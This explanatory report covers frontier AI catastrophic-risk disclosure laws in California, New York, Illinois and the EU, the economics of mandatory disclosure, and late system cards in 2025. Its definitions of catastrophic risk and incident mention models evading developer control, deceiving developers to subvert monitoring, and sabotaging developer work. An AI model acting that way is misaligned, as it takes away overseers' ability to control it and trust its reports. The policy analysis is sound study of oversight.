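# Does Mandatory Disclosure of Catastrophic-Risk Assessments Change What AI Companies Say Publicly?

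## What must AI companies publish about catastrophic risk?

Mandatory disclosure of catastrophic-risk assessments means that developers of the most capable AI models must publish how they look for and manage the risk of very large harms, such as a biological attack or a model that escapes human control. They must also summarise their findings when they release a new model. Regulators do not approve the model beforehand or set a limit on its risk. California was the first US state to enact such a requirement. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027, and the European Union has related rules under its AI Act.

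It is hard to establish whether these duties change what companies tell the public, because a company may rewrite its safety documents for reasons unrelated to the law, and a longer document may not inform readers any better.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, the kind that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build these models publish two main kinds of safety document. A framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, applies to all of a company's models. It describes which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, which test results it would consider alarming, and what it would do then. A system card, which some companies call a model card, comes out with a single model and reports the tests on that model.

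Companies were publishing both documents before the laws required them. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, those without a framework would publish one before the next summit, in France. The update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Nobody could enforce the commitments, but twelve developers had published frameworks before any law required it, and a few of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had done so before Seoul. A disclosure law therefore has to be judged against the voluntary publication that was already well under way.

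California's legislators turned to SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom also convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", relying on transparency to keep developers accountable. The findings at the start of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) acknowledge that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but say that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The findings call for reporting that is "mandatory, standardized, and objective".

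### Who SB 53 covers, and which risks

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Most of the duties apply only to the covered companies, which are "large frontier developers" that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

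The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow and does a lot of work. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
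- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that anyone could find in a similar form elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Slow or diffuse harms, such as lost jobs or a gradual spread of false beliefs, are also excluded, however large they become, because they do not arise from a single incident of a listed kind. A company can leave them out of its framework and still comply.

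### The framework

A covered company must "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish a framework. The California Legislature listed ten subjects for it. The company has to describe how it:

- draws on national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
- defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applies mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
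- reviews assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively internally;
- uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
- updates the framework, and decides when a modified model needs a new report;
- protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
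- governs itself so that all this actually happens;
- manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

Internal use here means the company's own use of a model, whether or not it ever releases that model.

SB 53 requires a company to "comply with" the framework it publishes, but the act sets no threshold for, say, how much help with a pathogen is too much. The company writes its own threshold, and the state can penalise it for ignoring that threshold once it is published. The act also leaves open how precise the threshold must be. Ten months after the duties began, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) still counted the proper level of detail in frameworks among the choices facing California in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law.

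Covered companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. If a company makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the modified version and a justification. The act does not define "material". A sensible reading is that a change is material if it alters what a commitment requires, such as its scope, threshold, strength or consequence, but not if it only corrects a typo or adds a heading. The act also does not require companies to mark or list the altered passages, or to give notice before a change takes effect. Readers who want to know exactly what changed may have to compare the old and new versions themselves.

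### The report on each new model

A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report's basic contents resemble a product label more than a risk assessment: the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and general restrictions on use.

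Covered companies must also summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework for that model. The act does not require companies to hire third-party evaluators, but a company that used none would have to disclose that.

The California Legislature did not define "summary", set a minimum length, require any particular test or provide a template. A company can meet the duty with a system card that contains the listed information, which spares it from writing a second document. But this also means each company keeps using its own format, even though the Legislature called for standardised reporting in the act's findings.

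Deployment means making the model available to an outside party to use, alter, copy or build into other software. Sharing a model mainly so that someone else can develop or evaluate it does not count. A model that stays inside the company therefore never triggers a public report, even though using it may carry considerable risks. Instead, the company sends the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

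Companies may also redact parts of what they publish, but only to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for it allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

### Incident reports

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an authority suited to the emergency, such as the police.

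The term covers four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The second and third are loss of control of a model and theft of model weights, but only if they cause death or bodily injury. If thieves copied a company's best model and hurt nobody, the company would have no incident to report under that heading. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

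The public does not see the individual reports. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary of them each year.

### False and misleading statements

SB 53 also regulates what companies say outside the required documents. No frontier developer, large or small, may say anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks its frontier models pose or how it manages them. Covered companies also may not make such statements about implementing or complying with their framework. The wording is not limited to any medium, so on a plain reading it applies to interviews and social media posts as well as system cards.

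A good-faith exception applies to a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive's sincere claim does not qualify if no careful person would have believed it. The exception covers only statements, so it does not excuse a company that fails to publish a document or departs from its own framework.

The definition of catastrophic risk also limits the ban. The ban normally wouldn't cover a false claim about how often a model gives bad medical advice, or about its skill at cyberattacks too small to reach the thresholds. A company that says nothing about a subject is mostly safe from the ban, but the omission could make something else it has said misleading, and the publication duties still apply.

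Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state Attorney General can sue for them. They apply to missing or deficient documents, unreported incidents, prohibited statements and breaches of a company's own framework. For a company with revenue above $500 million, the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. However, the act does not specify how to count violations when, for example, a company repeats a misleading sentence in ten places. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones face no fine under that clause if they neglect their duties under the act.

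The act also forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing these risks who report a violation or a serious danger. The state may therefore get information from employees as well as from the companies' own documents.

### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and two of them have largely copied it. John Bailey compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The table shows where each document goes under the state laws and the EU's Code of Practice.

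| Document | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Public | Public | Public | AI Office in full; public in summary, if necessary |
| Report on a new model | Public | Public | Public | AI Office in full; public in summary, if necessary |
| Summary of risk from internal use | State | State | State | No separate document |
| Incident report | State | State | State | AI Office and national authorities |
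| Statement of ownership and contacts | None | State | State | None |
| Independent audit of compliance | None | None | Both, with redactions | None |

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

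Much of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches SB 53 word for word, including the thresholds, the definition of catastrophic risk, the contents of the transparency report, the 30-day rule, the redactions, and the ban on false statements with its exception. Some of the differences are small but affect disclosure. A California framework "describes" how the company "approaches" the ten subjects, while a New York framework "describes in detail" how the company "handles" them. New York developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or having enough facts to reasonably believe it did. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

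New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must file a statement with the office listing their ownership and contacts, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed. California has no such list, so outsiders have to work out whether a company is covered from its revenue and estimates of its computing power. More important in the long run, New York's office can write rules, including further publication requirements. It could try to specify what a summary must contain without waiting for a new statute. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power over published documents under SB 53.

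Illinois went further with a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights its yearly independent audit, which neither of the other states requires. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the company may have no financial interest in each other. The auditor sees unredacted material, assesses the company's internal controls and reports any material deviation from the disclosure duties. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Readers would get, for the first time, a required account of a company's compliance written by someone other than the company. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in machine-readable form. Its 72-hour incident deadline and its penalties, $1 million and then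 $3 million, resemble New York's.

The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and undergo audits begin on 1 January 2028. The clause on transparency reports gives no date, so read literally it requires them from 2027, a year before Illinois requires the framework whose assessments they are supposed to summarise. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), however, lists only the filing with the state and the whistleblower duties as starting in 2027. This may matter little in practice, because California already requires the same report from covered companies.

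Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them substantially harmonised and in effect a national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. For public documents, the texts of the laws better support the first view, because a company could use one framework and one system card in all three states if they were detailed enough for New York and machine-readable where Illinois requires it. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, filings and audits.

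### The EU Code

The European rules divide information differently between the public and the regulator. The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers can meet those duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and those that do not sign it must show compliance by other means. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission is due to begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

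The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to write a framework and, for each model, a Model Report that sets out its risk assessment and mitigations. The company must send the full framework to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, within five business days of its confirmation. It must send the full Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, with a short extension in some cases. Updates to the framework must include a changelog explaining how and why it changed, which is more than SB 53 requires.

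Signatories publish summarised versions of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A published summary of a Model Report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the mitigations at a high level. Signatories need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies under the Code as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. In those cases, and wherever publication is not necessary to address the risk, only the AI Office receives the report. California does nearly the reverse. A covered company must publish a summary for every new frontier model it deploys, but the state has no routine right to the full assessment.

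The Code sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harms such as serious injury to a person's health. The AI Act has no direct counterpart to the American ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but it penalises providers that supply incorrect or misleading information to the Commission on request. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, that is far more than the maximum penalty for a single violation in California.

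As of early December 2026, only the Californian and European duties had begun, the European ones five months before California's. A company subject to both was already preparing documents for the EU when SB 53 took effect, so either set of duties could have contributed to a change in its public documents in 2026.

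## Why might a disclosure law produce more detail, or less?

Economists have debated since the early 1980s whether sellers need a law to make them reveal what they know about their products. Some of their arguments imply that a duty to disclose brings out more information, and others that it leads companies to write more vaguely or avoid finding things out. Each of these effects would show up differently in the documents that AI companies publish.

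### Why companies might disclose without a law

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) argued that sellers who cannot lie will voluntarily reveal what they know. The economist Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year.

Suppose four companies each sell one AI model, and customers will pay 100 minus the harm they expect from it. Each company knows the expected harm from its own model, which is 10 for company A, 20 for B, 30 for C and 40 for D. If all four stay silent, customers assume the average, 25, and pay 75. A can charge 90 if it publishes its assessment. The other three then have an average of 30 and can charge only 70, so B publishes and charges 80. That leaves C and D with an average of 35 and a price of 65, so C publishes and charges 70. D gains nothing by publishing, but customers can now infer from its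 silence that its expected harm is 40. Economists call this process unravelling.

Grossman's example is a box that can hold up to 100 apples. A seller who says it contains at least six must have exactly six, because if it contained seven he would have said seven. The argument works even for a monopolist, since buyers assume the worst consistent with what the seller has said. In such a market, a duty to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying. SB 53 contains both, so if this reasoning held for AI models, the ban on misleading statements would matter and the publication duties would change very little.

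But unravelling requires that buyers can easily check the seller's statements. They can count apples, but Grossman points out that nobody can easily verify a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A company's statement that its safeguards are adequate is more like the doctor's claim. Grossman's substitute for checking is a warranty that pays out if the product breaks down. A warranty against catastrophe would have to cover people who never bought the product, and the damage could exceed the company's total assets.

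Buyers must also care about the risk. Most victims of an engineered epidemic would never have bought anything from the company whose model helped to cause it. A business choosing a coding assistant therefore has little reason to pay less for the one that poses more catastrophic risk. Pressure to disclose has to come from others, such as employees, investors, governments and customers who fear for their own reputation. Twelve developers published frameworks before any law required them, so some such pressure clearly existed. But it is probably weaker and more uneven than the pressure on an apple seller.

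### Why silence can last

Unravelling also stops early if disclosure is expensive, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose publishing costs each of the four companies 6. A and B still publish, but C stays silent with D because that gets it 65, while publishing would leave it with 64. For an AI company, the cost includes staff time and the harm from giving away clues that help rivals and details that help attackers get round safeguards.

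Gilson explains in *Value Creation by Business Lawyers* that silence then becomes a "noisy" signal, because it may mean bad news or only that disclosure is expensive. He thought this mattered less when one company buys another, since the two sides can sign a confidentiality agreement and talk. A large customer of an AI company may be able to do the same, but the public cannot.

Another obstacle is that outsiders may not know whether the company has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings, partly because investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who has none.

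If the example also includes four companies that have not tested their models, and whose expected harm averages 25, customers cannot distinguish them from companies hiding a result. A and B still publish. The six silent companies (the four untested ones plus C and D) have an average expected harm of about 28.3, so each can charge about 71.7. C would get only 70 by publishing and D only 60, so both stay silent. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) write in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that such firms "ride on the coattails" of firms that do not know their own risk.

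If a voluntary system card has no section on whether a model might sabotage its developer's work, a reader can't tell whether the company found nothing, found something or never looked.

A reader could ask a company for more detail. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, observe that if the law makes a seller answer such a question truthfully, voluntary disclosure becomes mandatory. SB 53 imposes only part of that requirement. It bars a company from giving a materially false answer about catastrophic risk, but lets the company decline to answer outside its required documents.

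### What a legal duty could add

A legal duty to publish sets a minimum, though it does more to ensure that a report exists than to determine what it contains. When two companies are racing to release similar models, each may be tempted to release its model before its safety report, or to drop the report. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 that contains the publication duties, requires the report before or at deployment. A company that waits to finish its report no longer has to worry that a covered rival will skip one. The requirement should matter most for companies that published least before 2026, and during the weeks when competition is tightest.

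Requiring every large company to report could also protect those that publish bad news, because they would stand out less. Unravelling depends on readers treating silence as a bad sign. If they read nothing into silence, the one company that reports a worrying result looks more dangerous than rivals that have the same result but don't report it. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* supports part of this. In its model, even a small fraction of customers who always assume that a product is safe reduces the incentive to disclose voluntarily.

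Mandatory reports may also be easier to compare. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), experts convened by Governor Newsom wrote that AI companies had not settled on transparency norms and that there was "systemic opacity in key areas". They favoured publication requirements based on clear standards from policymakers, and independent checks on safety claims.

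According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators responded to opposition concerns by dropping a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030. SB 53 still gives companies a common list of subjects to cover, but no template. The list helps readers interpret omissions, because they can see when a company has left out something the law asked for. They still cannot compare two companies' results if the companies ran different tests.

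### Why a duty could make documents vaguer

A company might promise in its framework that a named outside laboratory will test every model before release. If the laboratory is late and the company releases a model anyway, it has broken its framework and may owe a penalty under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A company that promises only "appropriate external input" may test just as well, but no one could prove that it broke its promise. A lawyer can reduce the first company's exposure by making its promise vaguer, which is much cheaper than changing its testing.

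The ban on misleading statements creates similar pressure in system cards. A precise figure is easier to disprove than "we believe the risk is low." The good-faith exception reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. Cautious wording may be more accurate if the evidence is weak, but vague wording is worrying if the company has a clear result.

Formal models give mixed support to the fear that legal penalties reduce disclosure. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, studied firms that investors can sue for hiding bad news. In their model, the threat of lawsuits leads firms to disclose less good news, because investors take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong and firms have less need to reassure them. But Marinovic and Varas also found that a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get information to investors, particularly when the information has commercial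 value to the firm.

In the model in Dye's *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (2017), sellers disclose less often when the damages for withholding information rise, or when buyers are more likely to catch them. This is probably because buyers expect compensation if the seller has hidden something, so they pay more for an item that comes without an estimate. The result applies poorly to SB 53, because its penalties do not compensate customers. The model is a reason not to assume that larger fines always produce fuller reports, but it doesn't predict that California's fines will reduce disclosure.

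A required minimum can also become the norm. Before 2026, staff who wanted a fuller system card could point to the best one a rival had published, but now a colleague can reply that the statute requires only a short list of summaries. Under the act, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice. Extra detail brings a developer no legal credit and adds statements that someone could call misleading.

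This argument is weaker for companies that already published much more than the act requires. They presumably had reasons to publish, such as recruiting researchers or persuading governments to trust them, and SB 53 did not remove those reasons. A company that never saw much benefit in publishing seems more likely to disclose only the minimum. Economists have long treated mandatory and voluntary disclosure as linked. For example, *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers a theory of how changes in reporting requirements affect what firms disclose voluntarily.

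Companies may also report their results in less detail. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, analysed sellers who choose their own test and decide whether to reveal the result. They concluded that pass/fail tests are likely to dominate, and that a regulator could improve the information in the market by raising the standard for a pass. AI frameworks already suit this format because they are built around thresholds. Reporting that "the model did not reach our threshold" satisfies a reader who wants a verdict but conceals how close the model came. A company that sets its own threshold also chooses how hard the test is to pass.

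### Why a company might choose not to know

A company that has done little testing can comply with every disclosure rule and still reveal little. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, called the effect of disclosure rules on testing paradoxical because "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

In their model, testing is free. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers know that any seller could have tested, so they suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result. Sellers avoid this suspicion by testing and publishing the results. If disclosure is mandatory, the law forbids sellers to hide results, so buyers infer that a silent seller has none and treat its product as average instead of bad. Sellers can therefore skip testing without arousing that suspicion.

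Real tests cost money, and more testing is not always better. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to investigate before a sale. A seller who can withhold bad results still gains from good ones, so it will pay for tests that are not worth their cost to society. Shavell concluded that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. If testing drops after a disclosure law, some of the tests no longer run might therefore have served mainly as advertising.

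Polinsky and Shavell later applied the idea to dangerous products, and the example of the eight companies illustrates their finding. Under voluntary disclosure, a company that tests has an equal chance of finding each of the four levels of harm, and can then charge 90, 80, 71.7 or 71.7, an average of 78.3. A company that does not test can charge only 71.7, so testing is worth about 6.7.

Under mandatory disclosure, a company that tests must publish the result and can charge 90, 80, 70 or 60 depending on what it finds, an average of 75. A company that does not test can also charge 75, because customers know it has no results to hide. Testing therefore no longer benefits the company, since it cannot withhold a bad result and customers no longer become suspicious if it publishes nothing.

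Polinsky and Shavell's full model is less extreme, because a firm that knows its risk can set a better price. Here *h* is the harm, π is the firm's profit and *N* is non-disclosure. Under a mandatory rule, testing is worth E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]), which is the average profit after learning the harm minus the profit when everyone assumes average harm. Under a voluntary rule, the firm gains π(*h*) − π(E[*h* | *N*]) if the result is good enough to publish, and nothing otherwise. Testing is then worth the average gain across all results, which is always more than its value under the mandatory rule.

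They concluded that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on the size of two effects. Mandatory disclosure gives customers bad news that firms would otherwise hide, while voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and so to more good news. They also noted that if a government could perfectly regulate testing, it should require disclosure, because firms could no longer respond by testing less.

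All this assumes that companies initially know no more than their customers, which is rarely true of AI developers. Their staff use a model for weeks before release and may have a good idea of what it can do. Bar-Gill and Porat studied sellers who already suspect a problem, such as a homeowner who thinks there may be water under the foundations and could hire a surveyor to check. If the main benefit of a survey is that someone can repair the damage, mandatory disclosure leads owners of the better houses to investigate too much, to set themselves apart. It discourages owners of the worst houses from investigating, even though surveys would be most useful there, because they want buyers to think their houses are average.

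Bar-Gill and Porat also considered a rule that makes sellers disclose only after the sale. This rule gives sellers a stronger incentive to investigate than disclosure before the sale does, but buyers learn too late to back out. SB 53 instead requires developers to publish the report by the time they release the model.

If a disclosure law discourages testing, the harm may be greater for catastrophic risk than the basic models suggest. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a test changes what customers buy but not how dangerous the product is. An AI company that discovers a danger can add safeguards or delay the release, which protects people even if the company publishes nothing about it. Bar-Gill and Porat likewise found that the case for voluntary disclosure is stronger when sellers can use what they learn to improve the asset before selling it.

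On the other hand, AI companies run many tests for commercial reasons. A company that sells a coding model will test how well the model finds software flaws regardless of disclosure rules. It has much less commercial reason to pay for a trial of whether novices could make a pathogen with the model's help, or to study whether the model would evade monitoring. If disclosure rules lead companies to avoid learning about risks, tests like these should be the first they skip.

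### A worked example of the decision to test

Suppose that testing a new model is worth 10 to a company, because it reveals faults and reassures customers, and that it costs 4. There is a 0.2 chance that the model is dangerous. If it is, and the company has to publish that result, it loses 40 through lost sales, delay and legal trouble. The company has three options:

- test and keep any bad result quiet, for a gain of 10 − 4 = 6;
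- test and publish, for an expected loss of 2, since 10 − 4 − (0.2 × 40) = −2;
- not test, for a gain of 0.

The company tests if it can keep the results private, but prefers not to if it must publish them. That preference depends on the numbers. The company would test despite having to publish if the loss from a bad result were less than 30, or if the chance of danger were below 0.15. When publication is required, the more likely the company thinks danger is, the more it gains by not testing. If it puts the chance at 0.4, it expects to lose 10 by testing.

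A binding duty to test changes the comparison because the company now expects to lose something by not testing. If it expects to lose more than 2 in penalties and reputation, say 5, it will accept the loss of 2, run the test and publish.

But the duty also has to specify the test. Suppose a weaker test is worth 5, costs 2 and detects only half of dangerous models. The chance of a published bad result falls to 0.1, and the company expects to lose 1 instead of 2, because 5 − 2 − (0.1 × 40) = −1. If either test satisfies the duty, the company will choose the weaker one. Even a regulator's detailed rule leaves room for weak testing. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and that mattress makers need not test how toxic the smoke from a burning mattress is.

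SB 53 indirectly creates a duty to test, because a covered company must comply with its own framework. If the framework promises a particular test for every new model, skipping that test is a violation. The company cannot avoid this duty by having no framework.

But the company writes the promise itself. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, a critical commentary, points out that the act does not even stop a company from releasing a model that fails the company's own tests. A company that regrets an expensive promise can revise its framework, though it must publish and justify the change. Having to do so publicly is some deterrent, but it may do more to stop a well-known company from deleting a test than to stop a new company from leaving that test out of its first framework.

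A company could also avoid the duty by experimenting outside its framework. The transparency report must summarise assessments that the company conducted "pursuant to" its framework, so on a plain reading it does not have to include an exploratory experiment run outside it. The company could learn from the experiment and keep the result private, which is the option worth 6 in the example. The ban on misleading statements limits this, because a company that found a serious danger could not then tell the public that it had seen no sign of one. It could still report only on the tests in its framework, provided that the omission did not make the statement misleading.

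Confidential reporting gives companies less reason to avoid testing. If a bad result went only to the state, and the company lost 5 instead of 40 as a result, testing would bring an expected gain of 5. SB 53 uses confidential reports for risks from internal use. The Assembly committee describes removing those assessments from public view as one of the concessions to the bill's opponents. By this reasoning, the change may also have preserved some testing, though the public does not see the results.

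### Fines, reputation and lawsuits

Whether a company tests and reports fully depends on what it expects to lose if it does not. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which equals about 18 hours of revenue for a company at the law's revenue threshold. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, it is 0.002 per cent of that total.

Lawyers disagree about whether the maximum fine is large enough to encourage compliance. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls it "a high ceiling" that is likely to do so, while the Stanford commentary says it may prove trivial for companies of this size. The worked example favours the Stanford view. If each unit is $1 million, the company loses $2 million on average by testing and publishing, so it would skip the test even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine. An earlier version of the bill set the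 maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly committee. With that maximum, the company would test if it thought it had more than a one-in-five chance of paying the fine.

Damage to its reputation could easily cost a company more than $1 million. The Stanford commentary describes the theory behind disclosure laws: once information is public, customers, investors and public pressure will discipline companies with little help from the state. This works best for failures that outsiders can see. Journalists and researchers will notice a missing system card within hours, but they may never hear about a test that a company decided not to run. Employees might hear about it, which makes the act's whistleblower protections more important for testing than for publication. But fear of bad headlines is also part of the 40 that makes the company reluctant to test.

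The effect of private lawsuits is harder to predict. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, but published statements can become evidence in cases under other laws. One is California's unfair competition law, which the state's Attorney General describes as covering "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". If a model contributes to a disaster, victims could cite a system card to show that the company foresaw the danger. They could also argue that a careful company would have run a test that this one skipped. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives companies reason both to test and to write cautiously about the results.

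Polinsky and Shavell's results depend on the kind of liability. Under negligence, where a firm pays only if it was careless, firms still have an incentive not to test, because in their model firms take enough care to avoid liability and customers still bear the harm. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm regardless of care, customers expect compensation and stop caring about the risk, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same outcome. This second result applies poorly to catastrophes, because a company can't fully compensate the victims if the damage exceeds what it owns.

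Fear of publicity and lawsuits will probably influence a large company's documents more than SB 53's fine does, and either fear could lead the company to disclose more detail or less.

Several mechanisms could operate at once without changing the average. A legal minimum improves the worst reports but may also make the best ones less detailed, so the average length could stay the same as the gap between companies narrows. Length is also a poor measure of vagueness, because qualifications can make a report both longer and vaguer. The incentive not to test is the hardest to detect, since a skipped test leaves no record unless the company used to run it or had promised to.

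| Mechanism | What company documents should show | What readers should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Unravelling | Full reports before the law, with little change afterwards | About the same |
| Legal floor | Fewer late or missing reports, mainly from companies that published least | More |
| Comparable reports | The same subjects covered by every company | More, if the tests are also similar |
| Protection for frank companies | Several companies reporting the kind of bad result they used to leave out | More |
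| Liability for precise statements | Fewer numbers, deadlines and named tests, and more qualified wording | Less, even from longer documents |
| Required minimum as the norm | The fullest reports shrinking towards the required list | Less from the most open companies |
| Incentive not to test | Fewer or weaker tests, especially those with no commercial use | Less, perhaps without noticing |

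## Have the risk reports released with new models changed?

If a legal duty to publish mainly raises the minimum level of disclosure, its most visible effect should be fewer late and missing system cards. Between March and July 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released an important model without a system card. By June 2026, the five leading American developers had all published results on biological and cyber risks for a recent flagship model. But part of that improvement came before SB 53 took effect, and outside experts did not give most of the companies higher marks for their risk assessments.

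### Late and missing reports in 2025

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and called it a preview. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, said the company had tested the model before release and a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". Fortune (2025) reported that Google still had not published a model card a week later.

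Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, about three weeks after the model's release. The six-page card postponed the results most relevant to catastrophic risk. Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon", and a detailed technical report once the model was generally available. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers later accused Google of a breach of trust because it had promised at the Seoul summit to "publicly report" its models' capabilities and risk assessments.

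OpenAI had already been late that year with the system card for Deep Research, its research agent, and in April it released GPT-4.1 without one. A spokesperson explained to the news site TechCrunch, in a statement reprinted by AllSides (2025), that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". According to CyberScoop, OpenAI had released safety reports with its earlier fine-tuned models. The testing company SplxAI then found that GPT-4.1 was three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. This finding falls far short of evidence of catastrophic risk, but it is the kind of information users would normally look for in a system card.

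Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI released Grok 4 in July without a system card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, more than a month after the release. It was the first model card xAI had published, according to the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

Google and xAI would probably have violated SB 53 had it been in force, provided that their models passed its computing threshold. A public preview counts as deployment under the law, so promising that results were "coming soon" would not have met its requirements.

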